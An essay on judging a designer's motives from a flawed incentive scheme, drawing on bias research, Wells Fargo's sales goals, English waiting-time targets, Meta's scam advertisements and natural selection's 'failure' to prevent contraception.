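Replications of this experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated a version of it with 890 people and found hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists that success and two failures. One of the failures is Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), which concludes that the original replicates poorly. Studies with other designs also support hindsight bias. A 2004 review by Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a modest average effect.

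An experiment that Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995 comes closer to testing how people judge a designer. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and about three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had declined the precaution and that the flood had come. Most of them found the city negligent, although it had made the same choice as most of the first group, who judged without hindsight. Telling participants to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

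Hindsight bias makes a designer seem to have cared less than they did. In the earlier example of a £45,000 repair and 10,000 calls, if the call-centre manager gave the failure a 34% chance but an onlooker supposes he gave it 57%, the onlooker's upper limit on what the manager would pay for a solved call falls from about £13 to about £8. The bias has less effect where someone wrote down a probability beforehand. A written warning also helps, but less, because hindsight makes one warning stand out from the rest. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff recalls that his first research was influenced by a history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The history showed how people blamed the American naval commander for missing signals hidden among many irrelevant ones.

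Fischhoff also distinguishes the bias from what we can properly learn from an event. If nobody knew how often staff would hang up on callers, many hang-ups are some evidence that the scheme made them likely, but much weaker evidence that the manager knew this.

In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter after an earthquake at L'Aquila killed about 300 people. Bernstein (2016) suggests that hindsight led the court to think the defendants should have known more than they did. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. The acquittals don't prove that hindsight caused the first verdict, since the trial also concerned what the defendants told the public.

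*Outcome bias* can mislead us even when we know exactly what the designer knew. In a 1988 paper, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition stopped him working. An operation would relieve his pain and was likely to lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it, and his physician decided to operate. Participants rated the decision higher if the man survived than if he died, although they knew that they had all the information the physician had. When asked, they said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

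A manager makes a sound decision if he turns down an expensive repair for a flaw that he reasonably thinks is unlikely to matter. If the flaw then causes great trouble, outcome bias will make the decision look bad. The same bias will make a reckless manager look better if he is lucky. Baron and Hershey asked about thinking and competence, not motives, so their experiments don't show that a bad result makes people suspect bad aims. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes a study in which bad outcomes strongly increased blame because they led people to judge the agent negligent. This could connect bad results to suspected motives, because someone who thinks a manager was negligent may go on to say that he didn't care.

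### When the designer only leaves things alone

*Omission bias*, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, favours a designer who fails to prevent a flaw. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, 1991) describes a tennis player, John, who dines with his opponent the night before a match. John knows that the house salad dressing will make his opponent ill, and hopes that he will eat it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it just before John can speak, and John says nothing. Most participants thought John's behaviour was worse when he recommended the dressing, even though his motive, his knowledge and the result were the same in both endings.

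Spranca and colleagues found that people who excused omissions often said that an omission doesn't cause the harm. They also noted that the harm from an omission would usually have happened even if the person had been absent or ignorant. This is a fair reason for caution when we don't know the motive, because a man who recommends a harmful salad dressing has probably thought about it, while a man who stays silent may not have noticed what his companion ordered. It is a bad reason once we know that he noticed, could easily have spoken and chose not to. The bias is therefore most misleading in cases like the call centre, where the manager has received a warning.

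Onlookers can also say either that the manager "introduced a scheme that leaves faults unsolved" or that he "didn't change the scheme". The first sounds worse, but before the launch he could have avoided the failure by holding the scheme back or rewriting it, and he did neither. A manager who inherits the scheme will probably be judged less harshly, and part of the difference is deserved because he may never have examined it.

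People also judge an action less immoral if it produces harm as a by-product than if it produces the harm directly, an earlier finding that Ziano, Wang and colleagues replicated in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*. An unsolved call is usually a by-product of a pay scheme, so a designer may benefit from both kinds of leniency. We can't assume that this leniency cancels out the effects of hindsight and a bad outcome, because the sizes of these effects differ from case to case and nobody has measured all of them in judgements of one designer.

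### Inferring values from costs

People reason much better about motives when they can see how much effort an action takes. Julian Jara-Ettinger, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz showed this with toddlers in a 2015 paper, *Not So Innocent*. The children watched one puppet work a toy easily and another need several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help someone else with it. The children preferred to play with the more skilful puppet but judged the clumsy one nicer. They seemed to understand that refusing an easy favour shows less goodwill than refusing a hard one.

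This is roughly the call-centre inference, applied to an easy fix and a hard one. The result also shows that people don't always excuse inaction. Neither puppet helped, but the children drew different conclusions about them based on how hard helping would have been.

Even babies may have a simple form of this ability. In a 2017 study, Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-olds a cartoon character that jumped a medium-sized barrier to reach one target but refused the same jump to reach another. When the character could then reach both targets freely, the babies looked longer if it chose the second, as though surprised. Making the jump puts a lower limit on how much the character values the first target, and refusing it puts an upper limit on how much it values the second.

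In *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a Unified, Quantitative Framework for Action Understanding* (2020), Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum had adults watch an astronaut cross different kinds of terrain, sometimes going out of the way to collect packages. The adults then estimated how tiring each terrain was and how much the astronaut wanted each package. Their estimates closely matched those of a computer model in which the astronaut weighed rewards against effort. Economists who infer values from choices make the same basic assumption.

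Agreement with the model shows that people reason consistently about effort and reward, but not that they would judge a manager correctly. The astronaut has few possible aims, and every route is visible on the screen. A manager's difficulties are often hidden, so a customer who assumes that a repair is easy can reason as well as the participants did and still wrongly conclude that the manager doesn't care. The toddlers had watched the clumsy puppet struggle, but customers rarely see a manager try to fix a scheme and fail.

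### What workers read into an incentive

Workers also judge designers and act on what they conclude. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole considered an employer who knows something the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant a job is or how likely the worker is to succeed. The employer's choice of incentive then reveals part of that knowledge.

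Suppose half of all jobs carry a hidden health risk. A worker would need £25 to make up for doing a risky job and £5 for a safe one. Employers offer a bonus for 80% of the risky jobs and 20% of the safe ones. A worker who is offered a bonus should conclude that the job has an 80% chance of being risky, and would need £21 on average to make up for doing it (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5). Without the offer, the chance is 20% and the figure is £9. The first £12 of any bonus therefore only makes up for the higher chance of risk that the offer implies. A £15 bonus makes the worker more willing to do the job, but if the employer later stops paying it, the worker will be less willing than if there had never been a bonus.

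In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, employers foresee this reaction and take it into account, though real employers may not. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a related idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Each participant playing a worker had 120 points and could give some to an employer, who received two points for each point given. Before the worker chose, the employer could impose a minimum. When the available minimum was 10 points, workers gave an average of about 23 if the employer left them free and about 17.5 if the employer imposed it. With a minimum of 20, the two averages were nearly the same, because the higher minimum forced the least generous workers to give more.

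Most workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. They seem to have reacted to the employer's decision and not just to the rule, because workers did not hold back in the same way when the experimenters imposed the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld also asked employers what they expected from workers who had no minimum. Employers who imposed one expected less than those who did not, so the workers were largely right to see distrust. These answers make this one of the few experiments in which we can compare a judgement of a designer's attitude with the attitude itself.

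The damage may usually be smaller than Falk and Kosfeld found. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people and published the results in 2012. They mostly found that control discouraged some workers, but usually not enough to cancel the employer's gain from the minimum.

A field experiment that Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier published in 2021 is more relevant to indifference to the stated goal than to distrust of workers. They found that an offer to give money to charity could backfire when the employer used it to get more work out of people. Workers apparently cared whether the employer's interest in the charity was genuine.

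Staff at the call centre might reason similarly if the manager keeps paying them per closed call after the supervisor's warning. Some will decide that he doesn't mind unsolved faults, and an agent who used to stay on the line out of a sense of duty may stop. The scheme would then do more harm than the payments alone, even if the staff had misjudged him. The manager could easily prevent some of this by telling them he knows about the flaw and explaining why he hasn't fixed it, though they would have little reason to believe him if he had never given up anything for the customers.

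## Organisations that keep incentive schemes they know are failing

Most incentive schemes belong to organisations, not to one person like the call-centre manager. People who suspect an organisation's motives often say that "the purpose of a system is what it does". If this is right, onlookers can ignore warnings, budgets and excuses, because the results alone reveal the purpose.

### The purpose of a system

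Stafford Beer was a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems control themselves. He used the saying in a 1979 book and later wrote that nobody should claim a system's purpose is "to do what it constantly fails to do". One of his examples was the railway near his home in west Wales. The nearest main-line station was forty miles away, and the small train he had to catch was noisy and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the railway's purpose was to discourage him from travelling by train.

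Beer admitted that this might be absurd. He argued that observers assign purposes to systems, and Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer does so by looking at what the system does. A tourist enjoying the same train could have assigned it a different purpose. So Beer was giving advice on how to describe a railway, and such a description doesn't show what its managers wanted.

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows advised watching a system for a while, because "purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals". This is sensible, since stating a goal is easy. But an organisation's behaviour includes both its results and what it does when a repair becomes cheaper or someone offers to pay for one.

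Anil Dash's *Systems* (2024) makes a more political case for the saying. Dash recommends assuming that "the machine is never broken". When American jails hold innocent people who can't afford bail, for example, he thinks we should regard the system as working correctly. He argues that people who believe an institution is supposed to do good tend to keep funding and defending it, while people who judge it by its effects will try to change it. He may be right about how to campaign, but a campaigner still needs to know whether the officials in charge are ignorant, indifferent or hostile, because information might persuade ignorant officials and will do little to sway the others.

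In 2025 the writer Scott Alexander attacked the saying "the purpose of a system is what it does" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Taken literally, he wrote, it implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, and that the purpose of the Ukrainian army is to be stuck in a stalemate with Russia. The hospital aims to cure everyone, but falls short because cancer is hard to cure.

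Many readers disagreed, one of them quoting Meadows, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (short for "the purpose of a system is what it does"). One reader argued that the hospital really is designed to cure two-thirds of its patients, since it would cure more with more money and doctors. Alexander answered that its administrators would love more money, but insurers and donors won't provide it. He also proposed a test. If the hospital were on course to cure 70% of its patients, nobody there would try to bring the figure back down to 66%. A supposed purpose that nobody would act on doesn't help us predict anything. This is close to Bratman's third test, which is whether someone tries again when a result fails to occur.

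Alexander accepted a weaker version, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and the people who claim that purpose don't change it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden purpose that matters more to them. He added that the failure may instead come from a hard problem, special interests or several causes at once, and that we have to look closely to find out.

The weaker version is much better, although "hidden purpose" is a little narrow. An organisation can neglect its stated goal for another that it also announces publicly. It can also fail for decades because no fix exists, as the hospital does. To apply even the weaker version, we need to know who foresaw the failure, what preventing it would have required and what the organisation did about it. Official inquiries and leaked papers sometimes provide this information.

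### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, gave its branch staff demanding goals for selling accounts and cards. Staff who missed them risked losing bonuses, promotions and their jobs. Many met the goals by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Consultants later counted about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts opened between 2009 and 2016.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) gives the fullest account of what managers knew. In it, the bank's independent directors set out the findings of an inquiry by an outside law firm. In August 2004, a manager in the bank's investigations department wrote a report on "gaming", or cheating to meet sales goals. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager concluded that staff felt they couldn't reach their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs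 if they missed them. Two other banks had changed their schemes and then dismissed far fewer people for cheating. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing its goals too.

The report's warning was specific and included a remedy that had worked elsewhere. The report went to the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher. That December, the group working on the problem sent Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, a memorandum that left out the report's content.

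In 2004 Tolstedt herself wrote to John Stumpf, who later became chief executive, about banks that encouraged staff to sell needless extra accounts. She thought that a bank which then rewarded its staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". In January 2020 the bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), began proceedings against Tolstedt and four colleagues. The OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, which contains allegations rather than findings, describes several other warnings that she received directly. It alleges, for instance, that an employee told her in 2012 that managers had raised the goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level.

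That year regional managers also urged her to stop rewarding staff for selling a second current account to someone who already had one. She didn't agree to even a trial until 2016. The bank raised its goals every year until 2013 and then reduced them slightly. Executives called some of their targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

They feared that prevention would also lose them sales of accounts that customers did want. Witnesses said that Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the goals, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. A member of his team warned in 2012 that strict enforcement could cause a "severe decrease in attempts". In Arizona, the regional head told a manager to make sure that customers put money into at least 87.5% of new accounts, but not to aim for 100%, because of the "opportunity costs".

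These remarks suggest that executives regarded the useless accounts as a side effect and would presumably have been glad if every account had been a good one. The OCC alleges that unauthorised products also inflated the number of products per household, a figure the bank advertised to investors, which would have given the executives a reason to want them. But the directors' consultants calculated that removing every unfunded or potentially unauthorised account would have lowered this figure, then about 6, by no more than 0.04 in any quarter. The calculation covers only accounts opened from 2011 to 2015 and doesn't remove those that customers funded but didn't need. Even so, the fake accounts seem to have been worth little to the bank compared with the genuine sales that the pressure produced.

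The bank's handling of its monitoring is stronger evidence against it. According to the OCC, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of moving customers' money without permission to make new accounts look active. The bank referred an average of three of them for investigation. After the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the cheating in late 2013, the bank paused this monitoring for about seven months, allegedly to limit the number of dismissals. The pause is hard to explain if the bank wanted to protect its customers, but an indifferent bank might have done it because each cheat it caught meant losing an employee and made the problem look bigger.

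Stumpf may have misunderstood the evidence he saw. In 2013 he learned that the bank dismissed about 1% of its branch employees each year for such cheating, and he took this as proof that the other 99% behaved well. The figure included only employees who were caught, and he later conceded that 1% was too high.

In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million on the bank, which abolished the goals from 1 October. Evidently it could do without them once keeping them became expensive enough. A former chief executive later put the total cost of the affair at tens of billions of dollars, but using that figure to judge what executives were willing to risk in 2012 would be hindsight.

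The bank no longer defends its conduct. Wells Fargo (2017) accepted the findings of the directors' report, and after the OCC brought its charges, Wells Fargo (2020) told employees that individuals should be accountable. In final decisions against three of the former executives, OCC (2025) found that they had failed to challenge the scheme, detect the misconduct or report it properly, and that one of them had given the regulator false or misleading information. These findings could all be true even if the executives did not want fake accounts.

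The directors had an interest in blaming the managers below them, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that their report passed over the board's own part in the scandal. But the emails it quotes are hard to explain away, and they support the fairly definite conclusion that Tolstedt's division gave much more weight to sales growth than to customers with unwanted accounts. The directors found no evidence that Tolstedt was seriously concerned about the effect on customers. The bank was open about its aim of increasing sales, and one of its slogans was "Eight is Great", meaning eight products for every customer.

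### Waiting times in the English health service

In the early 2000s, the British government set waiting-time targets for hospitals in England, published their results and put chief executives' jobs at risk if their hospitals missed the targets. One target limited patients' time in an emergency department to four hours. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes hospitals that brought in extra staff while officials were measuring their waits. Others made patients wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of dealing with them within four hours. Bristol Eye Hospital met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and at least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

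The government had been told about gaming. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that nine hospital trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists. A parliamentary committee published the Bristol evidence in 2003. The government kept the targets but lowered the emergency target from 100% of patients to 98% so that doctors could keep a few people longer for medical reasons.

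The best defence of England's waiting-time targets was that waits fell. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients waited more than four hours, compared with about 5% in spring 2004. Later studies suggest that much of the improvement was real, though some may have been fake. Carol Propper and colleagues found that long waits for hospital treatment fell in England relative to Scotland, where managers didn't face the same threats. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the four-hour target shortened the waits of the patients it affected by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14%. It also distorted some medical decisions, leading doctors to admit more patients than they otherwise would have.

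A sincere minister could therefore have kept the emergency target while knowing that some hospitals would game it, just as the employer tolerates some gaming because the bonus also buys real work. The weak checking is harder to excuse. Bevan and Hood argued that the system relied on an assumption that gaming didn't matter. They recommended better audits and less predictable measurement, neither of which would have required the government to give up the targets. But honest figures might have embarrassed ministers, and a minister who delayed an audit for that reason would be putting good headlines ahead of the patients in the ambulances.

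### Meta's scam advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells advertising space by auction and shows people advertisements based on their interests. Someone who clicks on a scam advertisement is therefore likely to see more of them. In November and December 2025, Reuters published articles based on Meta's internal documents. The articles are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

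Meta's staff had foreseen the problem in detail. In late 2024 they projected that about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day. A review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

Meta also knew how to prevent some of the harm. In 2024 a special team tackled banned advertisements from China, which made up 19% of the more than $18 billion Meta earned from Chinese advertisers. Within about six months the team had cut that share to 9%. After what one paper called a follow-up from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

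A company that was merely indifferent to the failure would have cancelled this repair because of the money it was losing, so the cancellation doesn't show that Meta wanted the failure. The repair worked, but it was still costing Meta perhaps as much as $1.8 billion a year if no other advertisers took the place of the banned ones. Indifference could also explain how Meta treated its biggest customers. It blocked a small advertiser after at least eight reports of financial fraud, while some large accounts collected more than 500 without being shut down. Meta gave this special treatment to advertisers who spent a lot, whether or not they were criminals, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court looked for special treatment of criminals when it considered the gun manufacturers.

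According to a Meta paper from November 2024, the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk earned the company $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. The paper also records that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. As Reuters reports it, the comparison leaves out victims' losses. Other papers may include them, but an organisation that gave those losses much weight would probably have counted them here.

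Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the papers gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, since it included many legitimate advertisements, and he denied that Meta had a policy of acting only under pressure. He said the China team was always temporary and Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. He also said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That is some evidence of effort, but people may also stop reporting scams if nobody responds, and staff estimated in 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports from users about scam messages.

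In 2026, Meta and YouTube faced a Los Angeles jury over the design of their platforms. A 20-year-old woman, KGM, testified that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) summarises the verdict of 25 March as a finding that the companies had designed their platforms to hook young users "without concern for their well being". *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives the total award as $6 million, of which Meta must pay 70%. The jury split 10–2 on questions about negligence, according to the Daily Journal, and also found that both companies had acted with malice.

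Most people use "malice" to mean wanting to hurt someone. California law also uses it for despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so the jury didn't have to decide whether the companies wanted children to suffer. In June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

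### Limits put in writing

Meta's papers are better evidence of its aims than the figure of fifteen billion scam advertisements a day. A company doing everything it could against clever criminals could still show that many, just as a devoted hospital could still have a one-third failure rate. The papers record what staff believed and what they were willing to give up, and staff wrote them before anyone knew how things would turn out, so hindsight can't have distorted them.

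The most revealing document, from February 2025, shows that in the first half of that year the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could take no action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit shows how much revenue Meta was willing to lose to prevention, at least for one team over six months. From outcomes alone, an onlooker would have to guess what prevention would have cost and whether the designer thought it worthwhile.

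The sum is small compared with the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from the riskiest scam advertisements. If each dollar of scam advertising removed cost Meta a dollar, the limit would have allowed the team to remove only about 4% of these advertisements. The team could probably have removed more, because another advertiser would often have bought the empty space. But the limit also had to cover honest advertisements that the team blocked by mistake.

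Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Another Meta plan partly supports him. The company aimed to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and other banned advertisements from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a fall of 2.8 percentage points, or more than 18 times the supposed limit. Replacement advertisements might explain part of the gap, and other teams may have had their own budgets. Still, it would be a mistake to treat $135 million as the most Meta would give up to fight scams.

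Meta also had a rule that it banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose that failing to ban a fraudster does harm *H*, and that banning an honest advertiser does harm *L*. If the probability of fraud is *p*, a ban is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

At the threshold the two sides are equal, so 0.95*H* = 0.05*L*, and *L* is 19 times *H*. The rule therefore makes sense for a company that thinks wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue. Meta also charged suspected fraudsters more for their advertisements, so *H* is only the harm that the higher price fails to prevent, which makes the ratio less shocking. But if the higher price stopped only half of the harm, Meta would still be treating one wrongful ban as equal to the full harm of 9.5 fraudsters.

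Internal papers can also mislead. Whoever leaks them chooses which ones, and a memo may reflect only one department's hopes. Staff also write less down when they expect outsiders to read it. At Wells Fargo, Tolstedt's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, didn't want certain information about sales practices in a presentation that regulators might see, and wrote that she would "rather we did that verbally". So the absence of a written limit is weak evidence that an organisation had none.

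### Who knew and who could act

The onlookers assume that "the designer" foresaw the failure and could have prevented it. In an organisation, one person may foresee the failure while another has the power to prevent it. The Wells Fargo investigator who wrote the 2004 report understood the problem but couldn't change the goals. The bank's chief risk officer had no authority over the branches either. When a regional manager told him about the pressure to sell, Tolstedt instructed the manager to stop talking to him.

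Other people at the bank had some power but thought the problem was someone else's responsibility. The auditors checked whether the bank caught cheats and left the causes to the managers of the branches. Raphaelson didn't think it was his job to police cheating. Even Stumpf and Tolstedt, the two most powerful people, may have been waiting for each other. One of Tolstedt's senior colleagues recalled discussing in 2012 whether to abolish the goals, but thought most people believed Stumpf wouldn't approve. In the summer of 2015, Stumpf challenged Tolstedt to try managing without the goals.

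An organisation can satisfy all of the premises even when none of its members is indifferent. Suppose three directors of the call centre's parent company vote on whether to repair the pay scheme. All three care about customers and would pay for the repair if they thought the failure was likely and the price was reasonable.

| | Is the failure likely? | Is the price reasonable? | Vote on the repair |
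|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | For |
| Second director | Yes | No | Against |
| Third director | No | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Against |

According to the minutes, the board thought the failure likely and the price of the repair reasonable, but rejected the repair anyway. In an individual, that would be good evidence of indifference. Here it results from counting the votes on each question separately, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma.

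Bargaining causes a related problem. Suppose one director would pay nothing to have an extra call solved, another would pay £12, and they settle on £5. An onlooker who infers £5 from the company's choices has found a value that neither director holds. That figure may not predict the company's next choice either, if one director has gained influence since.

A reader suggested to Alexander that one could ask whether a system would switch to doing the same good without the harm. Alexander replied that the people within a system may disagree about the switch. He imagined a charity that could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, the staff and the donors would all agree to the switch, but the chief executive would refuse. If the charity's policy is a compromise among them, it isn't clear what "the charity" would do. He also gave the example of San Francisco,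 where some groups build shelters for homeless people and others fight police efforts to force people into them. Each group pursues its stated goal, but someone who treats them as a single system may conclude that its purpose is to preserve homelessness, which none of them wants.

An organisation that keeps a failing scheme may still have aims, and people in it may still be responsible. We can ask whether any one person knew about the failure, had the power to prevent it and could have done so at a sacrifice we can estimate. At Wells Fargo, Tolstedt met these conditions from 2012 at the latest. She had her own reasons for resisting, even if the bank's were confused. Organisations also sometimes deliberately keep bad news from the people who could act on it. The directors found that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson worked to stop information about the cheating from leaving their division, though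 they thought the two probably wanted freedom to handle the problem themselves and didn't mean to encourage it.

### The organisations nobody investigated

We know about Wells Fargo's emails because newspapers exposed the cheating and regulators followed, and about Meta's papers because reporters obtained them. We can't use a sample of scandals to estimate how often organisations that leave a flaw in place are indifferent to the harm. Suppose 1,000 organisations knowingly leave a flaw in an incentive scheme. In 700 of them, the people in charge care about the harm but find prevention too expensive, and in the other 300 they are indifferent. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second end up in a scandal, the public will hear about 37 organisations, 7 from the first group and 30 from the second. Anyone judging from those scandals would conclude that 81% of the organisations were indifferent,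 when the true share is 30%.

The percentages are invented, and the error could go the other way. Indifferent organisations may hide their failures better, or choose victims who can't complain. A caring organisation may write its dilemmas down honestly, which gives a reporter more to quote.

Organisations that repair a flaw after the first warning rarely appear in the public record. The public knows of the two banks in the 2004 report only because Wells Fargo didn't follow their example, and the directors' account of that report doesn't name them.

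## Designers known only through what they made

Even an organisation that nobody has investigated consists of people, and we know roughly what people want, what they find difficult and which mistakes they make. If somebody designed living things, our only evidence about the designer is the living things themselves. We have no record of what the designer foresaw or what the designer would have had to give up to fix a flaw.

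### Contraception and the Evolution Fairy

Sexual desire led our ancestors to reproduce long before anyone understood reproduction. It is a good proxy for having descendants as long as sex regularly leads to children, and contraception breaks that link. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, imagines an "Evolution Fairy" who cares only about how many copies a gene produces. He asks why she would make creatures who invent condoms when she could have made ones who wanted only to spread their genes. Those creatures would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as eating them reduced their chances of leaving descendants.

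Yudkowsky's answer is that no fairy decides which genes will be useful later. In an earlier essay, *An Alien God* (2007), he explains that a gene becomes more common when its effects put more copies of it into the next generation. Early animals couldn't reason about the distant future, but those whose brains rewarded them for eating fat and having sex left more offspring. When our ancestors began to reason, they used the ability to get more of the same rewards. Replacing those rewards with a single desire for descendants would have meant rebuilding the brain, and mutations change it only a little at a time.

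The onlookers' first premise is false here because nothing in the process foresaw contraception, just as Alice the engineer never thought of lava when she wrote her robot's reward function. The flaw is therefore no evidence about anyone's values.

Checking whether a designer turned down a repair with little downside also fails as a test of aims when the designer is natural selection. Yudkowsky mentions old elephants, which starve when their last set of teeth falls out. A painless death wouldn't reduce the number of their offspring, because they will have no more. If a manager turned down a repair with so little downside, we would suspect indifference or worse. But genes for a painless death don't spread, precisely because they make no difference to reproduction.

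We could draw the inference about an intelligent maker. Suppose she foresaw contraception and could easily have given us a direct desire for descendants, but didn't. That would show that she didn't want descendants above everything else. She need not have been unkind. Yudkowsky describes creatures who care only about their genes as killing themselves once they are too ill to be useful to their grandchildren, and a maker might well prefer creatures who enjoy music.

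### Whether contraception exposes a flaw

Natural selection doesn't want anything, so anyone who calls contraception a proxy failure has to choose the objective, and people disagree about what it should be. Writers on AI safety have argued about this because they often cite contraception as an example of a process that selects for one thing but produces minds that want another. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures success by the number of gene copies. Humans score more than 10,000 times as high on that measure as a typical species of great ape, so the essay counts our drives as a great success.

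A critic replied in the comments that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. He imagined a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of which slightly lowers the whole species' reproduction. The gene would spread until everyone had it, even if the species then died out. When the two writers continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), the critic came to think it makes little sense to credit evolution with an objective, since it doesn't plan ahead.

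In 2026 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong raised a different doubt, suggesting that people with a stronger drive to reproduce might have spent less effort on keeping a community together or thinking about their surroundings, which also help children to survive. The drives we have led to industrial civilisation and a population explosion. If someone had simply made our distant ancestors keener on having children, fewer people might be alive today. The contributor admitted that this was the most speculative part of the case, and a commenter wondered how anyone could measure it.

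Part of the reasoning is that selection could have given us stronger drives and didn't, so stronger drives must have had drawbacks. Leibniz reasoned similarly about the evils that God permits. The argument is no more reliable for natural selection, which often leaves a poor arrangement in place. In our eyes, for instance, the nerves run in front of the light-sensitive cells and pass back through the retina, leaving a blind spot. Yudkowsky points out that turning the cells round without rerouting the nerves would blind the animal, so small changes don't lead to the better design.

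Still, the contributor's doubt is fair, because nobody knows what harm preventing the flaw would have done. Even a maker who foresaw contraception and wanted many descendants might have left our drives alone if stronger ones would have done more harm during the long period before contraception became reliable.

### Why human makers are easier to read

The Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed how we reason from a work to its maker in *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State* (1748). Someone who sees a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and tools can infer that a builder is at work and that the building will soon be complete. Hume asked why we shouldn't also treat the world as a half-finished building and expect its maker to put everything right later.

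A friend in Hume's essay answers that the two cases differ because we know human beings from other experience. We can infer from a single footprint on a beach that there was probably a second one, which the sea has washed away, but only because we already know that people have two feet. Someone who knew human beings only from that print could infer just that something of the right shape had made it. God, the friend says, "is known to us only by his productions", and belongs to no species whose other members we could study.

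The friend concludes that we may credit an unknown maker with as much skill and kindness as the work displays, and no more. If a ten-ounce weight rises on a pair of scales, the weight on the other side must be heavier than that, but this gives us no reason to think it is more than a hundred ounces.

This is a serious problem for calculations like the one we made about the call centre. We invented the starting numbers there, but could improve them by studying managers. We can't improve the numbers for creators in the same way, because nobody can study 1,000 creators.

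### A mixed world

Hume made a more exact point about evil in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, which appeared in 1779, after his death. Philo, the sceptic of the dialogue, imagines a being of limited intelligence who has never seen our world but knows for certain that a good, wise and powerful maker produced it. On arriving here, this being would be surprised by the misery but would keep the belief, since there might be explanations beyond its understanding. Philo then argues that a being without this assurance, who had to work out the maker's character from the world, would find no reason to think the maker good.

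Two people can reasonably draw different conclusions about a maker from the same world if they start with different beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good maker has a 1% chance of producing a world with as much good and bad in it as ours, and an indifferent one has a 10% chance. Someone who was 99.9% sure of a good maker before seeing the world should be about 99% sure afterwards. Someone who was undecided between the two should be about 9% sure of a good maker.

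Philo adds that pleading ignorance doesn't help the undecided person, who has to infer the maker's character "from what he knows, not from what he is ignorant of". The possibility of an unknown excuse may stop us from concluding that the maker is bad, but it can't be a reason to think the maker is good.

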